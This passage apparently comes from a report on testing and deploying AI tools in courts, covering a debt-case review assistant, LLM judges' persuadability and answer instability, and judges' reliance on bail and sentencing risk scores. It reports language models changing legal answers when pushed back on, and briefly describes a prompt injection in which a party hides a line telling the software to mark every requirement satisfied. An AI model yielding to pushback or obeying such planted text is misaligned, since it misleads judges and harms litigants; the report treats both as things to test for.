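A similar problem arises if the guide simply adds up points, because an answer could earn credit for a subtle remark about the evidence even though its main conclusion is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this by sorting the items in a legal scoring guide by role, so that the grader can tell a core requirement, such as the statutory basis, from an optional extra or a penalty.

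More training isn't always better. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on general instruction-following tasks, using 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Those same 81 prompts were used to choose the best version of the model, so this modest gain is probably somewhat overstated.

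When the law changes, experts can rewrite the affected criteria without relabelling every case, but the developers still have to train and test the model again. If another language model does the grading, it also has to apply the new law, or it will reward the model for applying the old law.

### How the Los Angeles assistant reads a file

Worledge and colleagues combined written instructions with retrieval from the case file. They prompted OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and did not retrain it. The software handles a file in six steps.

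1. It converts the PDF pages, some of them scanned images, into text. The team compared several conversion programs on ten representative cases and chose one from Microsoft that preserves tables and headings.
2. It stores each page separately, so that a table stays together with its heading. It also gives each page a numerical representation of its meaning, which makes it possible to search for passages that use different words for the same thing.
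3. For each question, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant, depending on the requirement.
4. The model picks out the quotes and tables it needs to answer the question.
5. The software looks for each quote in the original file, ignoring differences in spacing and tolerating small mismatches. If it finds the passage, it replaces the model's version with a direct copy. If it can't, it discards the quote.
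6. The model receives only the surviving quotes and tables, and writes a finding of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a short explanation and citations.

The software repeats the search and the later steps for each sub-requirement. Some questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the software has to establish the date of the last payment before it can check the time limit.

The matching in step 5 prevents the model from presenting invented text as a quotation from the file. If the model quotes a sworn statement that the debtor last paid in March 2021, but no page contains those words, the software discards the quote before the model writes its finding. The team had the model collect evidence before writing its answer because earlier research had found that this order produces fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and the citations together.

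Matching can't recover a page that the search missed. In an average file of 55 pages, ten pages are less than a fifth of the material and four are about 7%. If the only valid declaration is on a page the software didn't retrieve, the assistant will report that the file has none. A missed page can also contain evidence of a problem, such as a statement with an earlier payment date than the one the assistant cites. The team found that the search rarely missed relevant pages in its 20 development cases, but 20 cases are too few to establish how often it would miss them across 30,000.

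Matching also cannot detect a wrong inference from a real quote. In an example the team shows, the assistant cites a sentence on page 2 of the complaint that gives the last payment date as December 4, 2022. This correctly answers whether the company stated a date. Citing the same sentence as sworn evidence for the date would be a mistake, because a complaint only states what the company claims. Matching would miss this mistake because the quote would still be accurate and the link would still work.

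Errors in step 1 may also go undetected. A scanned page has no text, so the software presumably has to match quotes against the converted version. If the conversion turned 2019 into 2018, a quote with the wrong date would still match. A reviewer who opens the highlighted page can see the original image and catch the error.

### Accuracy on the held-out cases

The team used 20 randomly chosen cases to improve its instructions to the assistant and set aside the other 168. This separation matters because developers who keep adjusting a prompt until it works on particular files may fit it to the peculiarities of those files. Twenty cases is also a small sample for finding rare problems. If 3% of files have a defect in the chain of title, there is about a 54% chance that a random set of 20 contains none, in which case the developers would not see how the assistant handles one.

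On the held-out cases, the assistant's findings agreed with the law students' majority labels between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. The figures cover 204 reviews because some cases count more than once. The last column gives the accuracy a tool would get by answering "Satisfied" every time, calculated from the number of defects.

| Requirement | Assistant's accuracy | Defects in 204 reviews | Accuracy of always answering "Satisfied" |
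|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 87% | 32 | 84% |
| Debtor's address | 89% | 19 | 91% |
| Chain of title | 92% | 6 | 97% |
| Request matches complaint | 93% | 18 | 91% |
| Charge-off balance | 94% | 14 | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 96% | 0 | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 98% | 0 | 100% |

The imaginary tool does better than the assistant on four of the seven requirements, so accuracy figures alone are a poor reason for a court to adopt the assistant.

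Worledge and colleagues report precision and recall only for the people in their study, but the table allows some inferences about the assistant alone. No file lacked a valid declaration or proof of agreement, so every error on those requirements was a false flag. The test therefore can't show whether the assistant would notice a missing declaration, which was the defect in the debt case at the start of this report. For the chain of title, 92% accuracy means about 16 errors. Even if the assistant found all six real defects, those errors would all be false flags, so its precision was at most about 27%.

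Before relying on the tool, a court could add more defective files to the test by searching its archives or by removing documents from files without defects. It would have to report the results for these added files separately, because a test set with many defects is a poor guide to how often flags will be right in daily use.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a court receives 1,000 debt requests, and 40 have a defect serious enough for rejection, which is the 4% rate from the Los Angeles audit. Suppose also that the software finds 90% of the defective files and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. All the numbers except the 4% rate are invented for this example.

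| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is 36 out of 84, or 43%. More than half the flags are wrong even though the software makes the right call on 90% of defective files and 95% of sound ones. There are 24 times as many sound files as defective ones, so a small error rate among them produces a lot of false flags. In general,

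precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

If the same software looked for a defect that affects 32% of files, the share that needed amendment according to the audit, its precision would be 89%. A precision figure from one court or one type of defect may therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the software works equally well in both.

By the same formula, cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 2.5% would raise precision from 43% to 60%. Finding every defect instead of 90% of them would raise precision only to 45%, but would spare four people a wrongful judgment.

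False flags add up when software checks several requirements. If each of seven checks wrongly flags 4% of files without defects, and the errors are independent, about a quarter of those files will receive at least one false flag. Assuming independence is a simplification, since one badly scanned page could cause several errors.

### Changing the defendant's name

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the assistant's accuracy depended on a defendant's apparent race or gender. They made eight versions of each of 155 cases, changing only the defendant's name throughout the file. They used names that people tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men and women.

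The largest difference in average accuracy between any two groups was 0.76 percentage points. An ordinary test might find no significant difference simply because the sample is small. The team also ran an equivalence test, which is designed to rule out differences above a chosen size, and it ruled out differences of more than two percentage points. The team thinks factual questions leave less room for bias than requests for an opinion.

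This is good evidence that names alone have little effect on the assistant's accuracy. It doesn't cover other signals of race or income, such as addresses and transaction patterns, which the team leaves for future work. The assistant could also be equally accurate for two groups while making mostly false flags for one and mostly missing defects for the other. This difference matters because a false flag usually helps the defendant by delaying or reducing the judgment, while a missed defect hurts him. Comparing both error rates for each group would show this, but it would take far more defective files than the team had.

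### Whether the better advocate wins

The Los Angeles assistant looks for facts in a file. A tool that drafts rulings also reads the parties' arguments, and it could favour whoever argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with language models as both advocates and judges.

The researchers chose 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 in total. Across 24,000 trials, the researchers gave 20 judge set-ups the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. Some of the set-ups used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides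 at random so that better advocates would not get better cases.

If one advocate wins m₁ times and the other m₂ times in n trials, the judge model's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

A judge model that ignored the quality of advocacy should score about 0, because each advocate would win half the time. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 0.25.

Every judge model favoured some advocates over others. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The lower figures are probably a little too high, because the formula counts any imbalance as persuasion, including imbalance due to chance. With about 100 trials for each pair of advocates, a judge model that chose at random would still produce a win rate of about 54% on average by this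 formula. The highest figures are far above what chance could explain.

A low score isn't necessarily good. The small model GPT-5-nano, set to minimal reasoning, had the lowest average score. Suttle and Lillis then reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties in the opposite order, and GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 58% of these trials, about as often as if it had chosen at random. It seems to have resisted persuasion because it couldn't tell the arguments apart. The most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still changed its decision in 11% of the trials, although the order of the parties has no legal relevance.

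Judges are supposed to be persuaded by better arguments, so it matters what the models responded to. Legal content seems to have played some part. When an advocate model argued against itself and only one version knew the arguments from the real case, that version won more often in all eight match-ups. But the advantage was small, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant. Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The models may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value.

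There was no comparison with human judges, who may be just as easy to persuade. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that finding out whether they are would require experiments on judges. He worries that a persuadable tool favors parties who can afford the best advocate, human or AI.

Another part of the experiment comes closer to most debt cases, where only the company argues. The judge models first decided a case on the facts alone, then received a single argument for the side they had ruled against. The share of decisions that changed ranged from 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% for one version of Qwen3-32B, an open model that a court could run on its own computers. Because the cases raised hard legal questions, the figures are more relevant to a tool that drafts a ruling from a company's unanswered brief. They don't carry over to a search for a missing declaration.

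Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its answer more often when the researchers presented the opposing argument as a reply to its earlier answer (55% of cases) than when they presented the argument alone (11%). If a judge argues with a chatbot until it agrees with her, its agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that she is right.

A court can run a similar test on any tool that reads arguments. Lawyers would write a strong and a weak brief for each side of some old cases, keep the facts the same, and see how often the recommendation follows the better brief. They should include questions with a clear legal answer, where the quality of the briefs should not change the recommendation. If reversing the order of the briefs in a real case changes the recommendation, the software could withhold it and show the judge only each side's arguments.

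### Repeated runs and reworded files

A language model may also give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models each of 500 questions 20 times. The questions came from federal appeals on which the judges had split. The temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, was set to zero. Across the runs, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed some of the contradictory answers and found none of the analysis unsound. The answers differed in how they weighed the same interests.

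Those models date from 2024. Suttle and Lillis tested newer models by repeating questions without any arguments. The models gave their most common answer between 71% and 97% of the time, so even the most consistent one sometimes changed its answer. The two studies used different questions and settings, so comparing them can't show how much stability has improved.

A court should run each held-out case many times and count how often the finding changes. Even 20 runs may not be enough, because software that gives a different answer one time in 20 still has a 36% chance of giving the same answer in all 20 runs. A finding that never changes can still be wrong, since the software may miss the same page every time.

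The next test is to change the file and check the finding again. Replacing "last payment" with "most recent payment" or reordering the exhibits shouldn't affect the finding. Moving the last payment to five years before the lawsuit must change the finding on the time limit to "Not Satisfied". A tool that passes only the tests where the finding should stay the same might be ignoring the file. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) applies both kinds of test to software that predicts which Chinese statute governs a case. It also tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction to the software inside a document. Courts need this test because one of the parties usually wrote the file, and a debt company could hide a line telling the software to mark every requirement as satisfied.

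Testers can also change the law and keep the facts the same. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) does this for Chinese environmental penalties. Each item presents a real case under the original provision and under an altered one, with the correct answer for each. A Los Angeles version could change the four-year limit to three and include a debt whose last payment was three and a half years before the lawsuit. If the assistant still answers "Satisfied", it is using the rule it learned in training, and the court will know that editing the instructions won't be enough when the law really changes.

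## What judges do with recommendations

A judge may follow the software's mistakes and reject its good advice, so good test results don't guarantee better decisions. Most research on how judges respond to recommendations comes from American criminal courts that use risk scores, where researchers can check later whether a released defendant missed court or committed a new crime.

### Why agreement rates can mislead

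A judge can misuse a recommendation in three ways. She can accept bad advice, which is over-reliance if she would have decided correctly alone. She can reject good advice. Or she can accept advice only when it fits what she already believes, which researchers call selective adherence. For example, a judge who assumes that unemployed people miss court might follow the tool's advice to require bail from them, but override the same advice for people with jobs. Whenever she follows the tool, her decision will seem to rest on a neutral score.

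A court can easily count how often its judges agree with the tool, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they reject its wrong recommendations or treat groups of defendants equally. Suppose two judges each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and every case has only two possible outcomes. Judge A accepts the 80 right recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones, so she makes no mistakes. Judge B accepts all 20 wrong recommendations and only 60 of the right ones, so she makes 40 mistakes. Both agree with the tool 80% of the time. A third judge could also reach 80% by following the strict recommendations for one group of defendants and the lenient ones for another.

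Agreement doesn't show that the tool had any influence, either. Judge A may have decided all 100 cases before looking at the screen. To measure influence, researchers need to know how often judges make the same choice without seeing the recommendation:

influence on agreement = agreement with the recommendation shown − agreement with it hidden

The Malaysian figures don't include how often judges would have chosen a different sentence without the tool, so they can't be used to measure its influence. Judges in Sabah and Sarawak departed from about two thirds of the recommended sentences. If they would have chosen a different sentence nine times out of ten on their own, the tool had quite a lot of influence, even though they departed from most of its recommendations.

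### The Dane County experiment

Researchers made this comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it as, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. It took place at the first hearing after an arrest, where a court commissioner chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. A signature bond is a signed promise to return to court, with nothing to pay. Cash bail requires the defendant to deposit money before the jail will release him.

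Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but the commissioner received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the defendant's age and criminal history, and a recommendation from the county's Decision Making Framework, its version of a release matrix. The framework could recommend cash bail, a response that APPR now rules out. A clerk assigned the case numbers in sequence and prosecutors couldn't influence them, so chance in effect decided which cases got a printout.

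Commissioners in both groups also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and the defence lawyer sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only the first case for each person. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's case counts.

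| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Commissioner's choice matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Commissioner required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout raised agreement with the tool's recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points, a net change of about one decision in 18. The standard error was 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points. Commissioners who saw the recommendation agreed with it three quarters of the time, but they would have made most of those choices anyway. Giving every defendant a signature bond would have matched the recommendation in 64% of cases.

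Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state in their review that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table, 70% is the rate for commissioners who did not see the recommendations.

When commissioners had the printout, they required cash bail more often if the tool recommended it and less often if it didn't. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed. An earlier report on the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), found that the type and amount of bail also varied much less. This could mean that similar defendants were treated more equally, or that commissioners paid less attention to differences between them.

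### Whether the decisions improved

A commissioner can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. Researchers can observe only the first error, because nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

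The random assignment gets around part of the problem. In each group,

share with needless cash bail = share who would behave on a signature bond − share who got a signature bond and behaved

Nobody knows the first share on the right, but it should be about the same in both groups because random assignment made them similar. That share cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can estimate how much the printout changed the rate of needless bail without knowing the rate in either group.

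In the case counts that Imai and colleagues report, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge had no printout, compared with 53.1% when the judge had one. Needless cash bail was therefore about 0.7 points less common with the printout. The share of defendants who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime was 22.4% without the printout and 21.3% with it. Chance could easily produce differences this small.

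Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for differences between the defendants. They found no significant change in either type of error for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The printout may still have affected some decisions despite this result. Suppose it improved 40 of the 948 decisions and made 20 worse. The error rate would fall by about two percentage points, which would probably be too small a change for a trial of this size to detect, and 20 people would still have received a worse decision because of the tool.

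The trial may also have understated the tool's influence, because the same commissioners decided cases in both groups. A commissioner who had seen hundreds of printouts might have started to decide cases as the tool would recommend, even without a printout.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the county had simply applied the tool's recommendations, it would have required needless cash bail significantly more often than the commissioners did. Commissioners who hadn't seen the tool's recommendation made a different choice from it in 284 cases, and the tool was stricter in 195 of them. Departing from the tool therefore probably spared some people needless bail. But the team found no significant evidence that seeing the recommendations helped commissioners choose the right ones to override. The best rule the team found was to show the recommendation only for people with high scores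 and a violence flag, which would have cut errors about new crimes by only about one percentage point.

### Influence without a benefit

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results for the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They call the change in decisions modest, but it was fairly large for some defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the tool was unavailable and 45% when it was available. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%.

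The tool didn't change what happened afterwards. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of the cases with the tool and 27% of those without it, and missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. The team concludes that the tool neither achieved the improvements the county had hoped for nor caused harm. Whether it caused harm depends on what counts as harm, because for every 100 people with a score of 5, the tool led commissioners to require cash from about 13 more of them, and some may have found even $500 hard to raise.

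Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the lack of benefit, but are certain of neither. The first is that the scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with low and high scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail rarely changes behaviour. The team estimates that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, or on a smaller cash bail but not a larger one. If the same share applies to people with a score of 5, the additional bail would have changed the behaviour of fewer than one of those 13.

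The second explanation also affects how to read the error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if paying bail would not have stopped them. A commissioner could therefore become more accurate by this measure without preventing any crime.

The prosecutor and defence lawyer could also see the tool's output when it was available. A prosecutor might have asked for cash bail because of a high score, and the commissioner might then have followed the prosecutor's argument instead of the printout. The trial measures the effect of giving the information to everyone in the courtroom, so it can't show how much the commissioners relied on it.

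### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Some judges may be much better than others at deciding when to override a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions in an American city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

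The city assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could compare judges who had received similar defendants. They also trained models to predict the decisions of each group of judges, to find out what information the judges were using. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when the researchers added details from the case reports, the models became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the others. This suggests that the successful judges were using the added information more consistently.

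The two groups seem to have paid attention to different things. The successful judges were significantly less likely to release people when the case had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of misbehavior.

The sample had only 62 judges, so the successful 10% is about six people. That is enough to show that judges differ, but too few to support a general guide to good overriding. The result still suggests that a court could tell judges which facts outside the score have proved useful locally and which have proved useless. Telling them only to "use their judgment" would encourage bad overrides as well as good ones.

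These results don't necessarily contradict the Dane County trial, where the tool alone would have done worse than the commissioners, because the studies involve different courts and measure different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared complete sets of decisions, while Angelova and colleagues looked at the decisions in which judges overrode the algorithm. The tools may also have made different mistakes, and judges have more good reasons to depart from recommendations that their court has set too strictly.

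### Following advice for some people and not others

Judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool in ways that depended on who the defendant was. The state introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but used their discretion so much that the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

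In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool led to longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. The total number of prisoners alone would not have shown this, as was also the case with cash bail in Dane County.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while race was associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The reviewers think these longer sentences may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

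Leniency based on age may reflect a disagreement about the purpose of a sentence rather than a mistake about risk. Youth can raise a person's risk of reoffending and also make him less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the tool suggests may accept its forecast completely but think mercy matters more. Stevenson and Doleac similarly interpret the pattern of departures as a sign that judges had other aims. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

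Departures based on race are much harder to defend. The pattern doesn't prove that any particular judge was biased, because judges see facts that the data don't include. But a court that monitors only its overall override rate would never notice the pattern. The tool itself may add to the problem. Stevenson reported racial disparities in both the risk scores and how judges applied them, according to a talk abstract published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021). Following the tool's advice more strictly would remove the disparity that judges added but keep the one in the scores.

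Imai and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same kind in Dane County, where the printout seemed to make commissioners more lenient towards women at all levels of risk but stricter towards men with high scores. With the printout, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The tool doesn't use sex as an input. The researchers call this evidence only potentially suggestive, and the women's figures come from just 400 cases. If the effect is real, commissioners gave the same advice more weight when it supported a lenient decision for a woman or a strict one for a man.

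Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges appeared to use the scores less over the years. The judges may have learned that the scores added little to what they already knew, or they may have returned to old habits. Either way, a court that evaluates a tool in its first few months may overestimate the tool's lasting effect.

### When following the tool protects the judge

A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it, because it gives her a defence if the decision turns out badly. If she releases a man who then commits a serious crime, the public may blame her, and she can point to the tool's advice only if it recommended release.

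In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright tested whether recommendations affect bail judges separately from the predictions behind them. She used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the explanation that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge by reducing her liability.

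Judges also seem to use the advice differently when they face more public attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges during competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed throughout. The judges were probably responding to the political risk, since nothing suggests that the advice improved for those few weeks.

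If a judge would have released a defendant without the recommendation, but detains him because departing from it might lose her the election, she signs the order without deciding the case on its merits. This isn't quite automation bias, because she doesn't overestimate the evidence, but it matters just as much to the defendant. Training her to understand the tool's error rates would do little to help, since she may understand them already.

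The wording on the screen can also matter. Two courts could show judges the same 20% risk estimate, with only one adding "release recommended". Albright's findings suggest that judges in that court would release more people in marginal cases, even though they would know nothing more about the defendants.

### The dispute over automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk tools or use them as a mental shortcut. They argue that the tools have had modest effects at most, that judges often override them, and that the tools' influence in Virginia declined over time. They think this should ease the fear of automation bias, especially among lawyers. As an example of that concern, they cite *Automation bias in public administration* by Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), which discusses the problem from legal and psychological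 perspectives.

Laboratory studies in the review also found modest effects. In one experiment, people who received algorithmic advice about defendants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, people with advice predicted more accurately than those without it but less accurately than the algorithm alone, which suggests that they rejected too much good advice. These participants were making predictions for a study, and their answers did not determine whether any defendant went to jail.

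Commissioners in Dane County departed from a quarter of the recommendations they saw, and from almost half of those for cash bail. This is strong evidence that judges don't simply obey risk scores.

The evidence is much weaker on whether judges sometimes over-rely on the scores. The Dane County trial compared average error rates, which can stay the same even if some decisions get better and others get worse. A modest average effect also doesn't rule out a large effect on some people, such as those with a score of 5 in Dane County or the marginal cases in Albright's study.

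Some of the effects in the review may also be larger than "modest" implies. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk assessment tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37%. If 40% of defendants would otherwise be locked up, about 30% would be with the tools. The meta-analysis rated the evidence as poor because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. The true effect may therefore be much smaller, but weak studies are also a poor basis for concluding that it is small. A fall in incarceration could also be a good result, and it doesn't by itself show whether judges checked the advice.

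Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, in research on automation bias, people's responses depend on their workload and way of thinking. A judge might treat a score as one fact among many when she has an hour for a sentencing hearing, but treat it differently when she has forty hearings before lunch. The Virginia results suggest that judges don't inevitably become more dependent on a tool, but they come from one state and one kind of decision.

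A court considering a risk score has reason to expect that the score will change some of its judges' decisions, but no good reason to expect judges to follow it blindly. The changes will probably affect some groups more than others and may not improve outcomes. The court therefore needs to look at the cases where the tool changed the decision, not just at the average.

### From risk scores to memos and drafts

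Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded tools that generate documents from their review, so their conclusion about over-reliance doesn't cover those tools. Judges might respond differently to a memo or a draft ruling, for several reasons.

Disagreeing with a draft takes more work than disagreeing with a one-line recommendation. A Dane County commissioner who disagreed with the printout could choose the other type of bond. A judge who disagrees with a ten-page draft has to change the outcome, rewrite the reasons and perhaps look up different authorities. If she is short of time, she might accept a result she would have rejected as a single line on a printout.

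A judge who receives a memo may also have less to compare it with than the commissioners had. They had a police officer's account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers, and the score added to that information. A memo that summarises a long file can be read instead of the file. If the memo leaves out the debtor's claim that he never received the lawsuit, the judge may know nothing else about the case that would make her suspect an omission.

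Judges can also spot omissions more easily in a score than in a draft, because a draft seems to cover the whole case. A judge who knows the nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment can see that the defendant's new job isn't one of them.

On the other hand, a draft gives the judge more to check. A score of 5 doesn't reveal that someone entered another man's convictions by mistake, but a memo that lists the convictions might. A draft also has to state the legal rule it applies, and an experienced judge may notice immediately if that rule is out of date. If judges check the reasons, they could reject bad advice more often when it comes in a draft than when it comes as a score. Such checks can fail, as they did when the chambers of two American federal judges issued documents with invented citations, but two cases can't show how often this happens.

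Concern about blame could make a judge more or less careful with a recommendation. A judge who follows a well-known risk score can point to it if something goes wrong. An AI draft would be harder to use as an excuse, particularly if she never disclosed it, so she might be more careful with it. But a confidently worded draft may reassure her that any other judge would have reached the same result.

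Virginia judges apparently lost interest in risk scores, but a court should not assume that the same will happen with drafting software. A judge rarely finds out whether a particular score was right, so she may see little reason to keep consulting it. But a draft saves her an afternoon's work every time, even when the outcome is wrong.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model on the Dane County cases. They gave Meta's Llama 3 the same information about each defendant that the risk tool used, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice in detail. The model would have required needless cash bail substantially more often than the commissioners did. No commissioner saw its answers, so the test measures the quality of the advice, not its influence on decisions. Commissioners might have rejected the explanations as too harsh or found them more convincing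 than the risk tool's score.

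## Deciding when and how the judge sees the recommendation

A court that adopts one of these tools has to decide when the judge sees its recommendation. She might see it before she opens the file, after she has formed her own view, or only once she has drafted the order. The court also has to decide what appears on the screen and what the judge must write down when she agrees or disagrees.

### Four arrangements for one debt case

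Suppose a debt buyer sued in February 2025 and now asks for a default judgment. The company states in its complaint that the debtor last paid in March 2021, which would put the suit within California's four-year limit. But a bank statement on page 38 shows that the March payment bounced and the last one to clear was in May 2020, so the company sued too late. The software relies on the complaint and recommends granting the request.

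If the judge sees the recommendation first, she follows the link to page 2, finds the date there and signs. This takes a minute or two, less than any other arrangement. This order protects her from overlooking a defect the software has flagged, but she will catch the software's mistakes only if she reads beyond the linked passage.

The court could instead require the judge to record a provisional view before the recommendation appears. She then has to read the file, and may find page 38 before she sees a finding that the date is fine. The court also gets a record of what she thought on her own, which is useful evidence that she made the decision. But most of the time saving disappears. At the pace of the law students who labelled the Los Angeles cases, 30,000 requests a year would take about 7,050 hours, compared with 2,000 hours at the attorneys' pace of four minutes each.

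The software could instead show evidence without a recommendation. It would list every payment date it found, with a link to each page, and the judge would work out whether the company sued in time. This would take her longer than with a finished finding, but much less time than reading 55 pages. The list guards against the software drawing the wrong conclusion from the right pages, because she would see two conflicting dates instead of one answer. But if the search missed page 38, the list would look complete and she would make the same mistake. The Administrative Justice Council has suggested this type of tool for British tribunals. According to Legal Futures' *Introducing AI “should be next phase of tribunal reform”*, it would flag relevant case law or procedural rules to judges in routine, low-risk matters.

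Finally, the software could check the order after the judge has drafted it. If she overlooked the bank statement on page 38 and drafted a judgment for the company, a flag could point her to it. This takes longer than deciding without the tool because she must also review the flags, so it won't reduce a backlog. A wrong flag is less likely to shape her reasoning, since she has already worked through the case. But she may be reluctant to revise an order she has finished writing.

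A court can mix these arrangements. For example, it could ask the judge for a provisional view before showing the software's finding on defects that lead to rejection, such as a lawsuit filed too late, and show the finding first for other defects.

### Two experiments on timing

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge better if they commit to a view before seeing wrong advice. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, which assesses how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it.

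The first experiment recruited 150 participants from Spain online. Only 12 reported work or study experience in justice. Each person read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two of the statements were somewhat ambiguous. Participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which was right in the first two cases and the opposite of what the witnesses suggested in the third.

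One group saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. The table shows how many people were accurate in the third case.

| | AI rating first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, rating off the screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
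| Decision with the rating on the screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The 29-percentage-point gap in the first row is statistically significant (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.29), so wrong advice harmed people's judgment even after it had left the screen. But the nine-point gap in the second row could easily be due to chance. Many people who had judged the case correctly on their own gave up the right answer when they saw the wrong rating.

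Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong rating, 15 in the group that saw it first and 10 in the other. By subtraction, 67 must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. Similarly, a judge who would have released a defendant might set a small bail as a compromise after seeing a high score. A court that counted only accepted recommendations would miss this effect.

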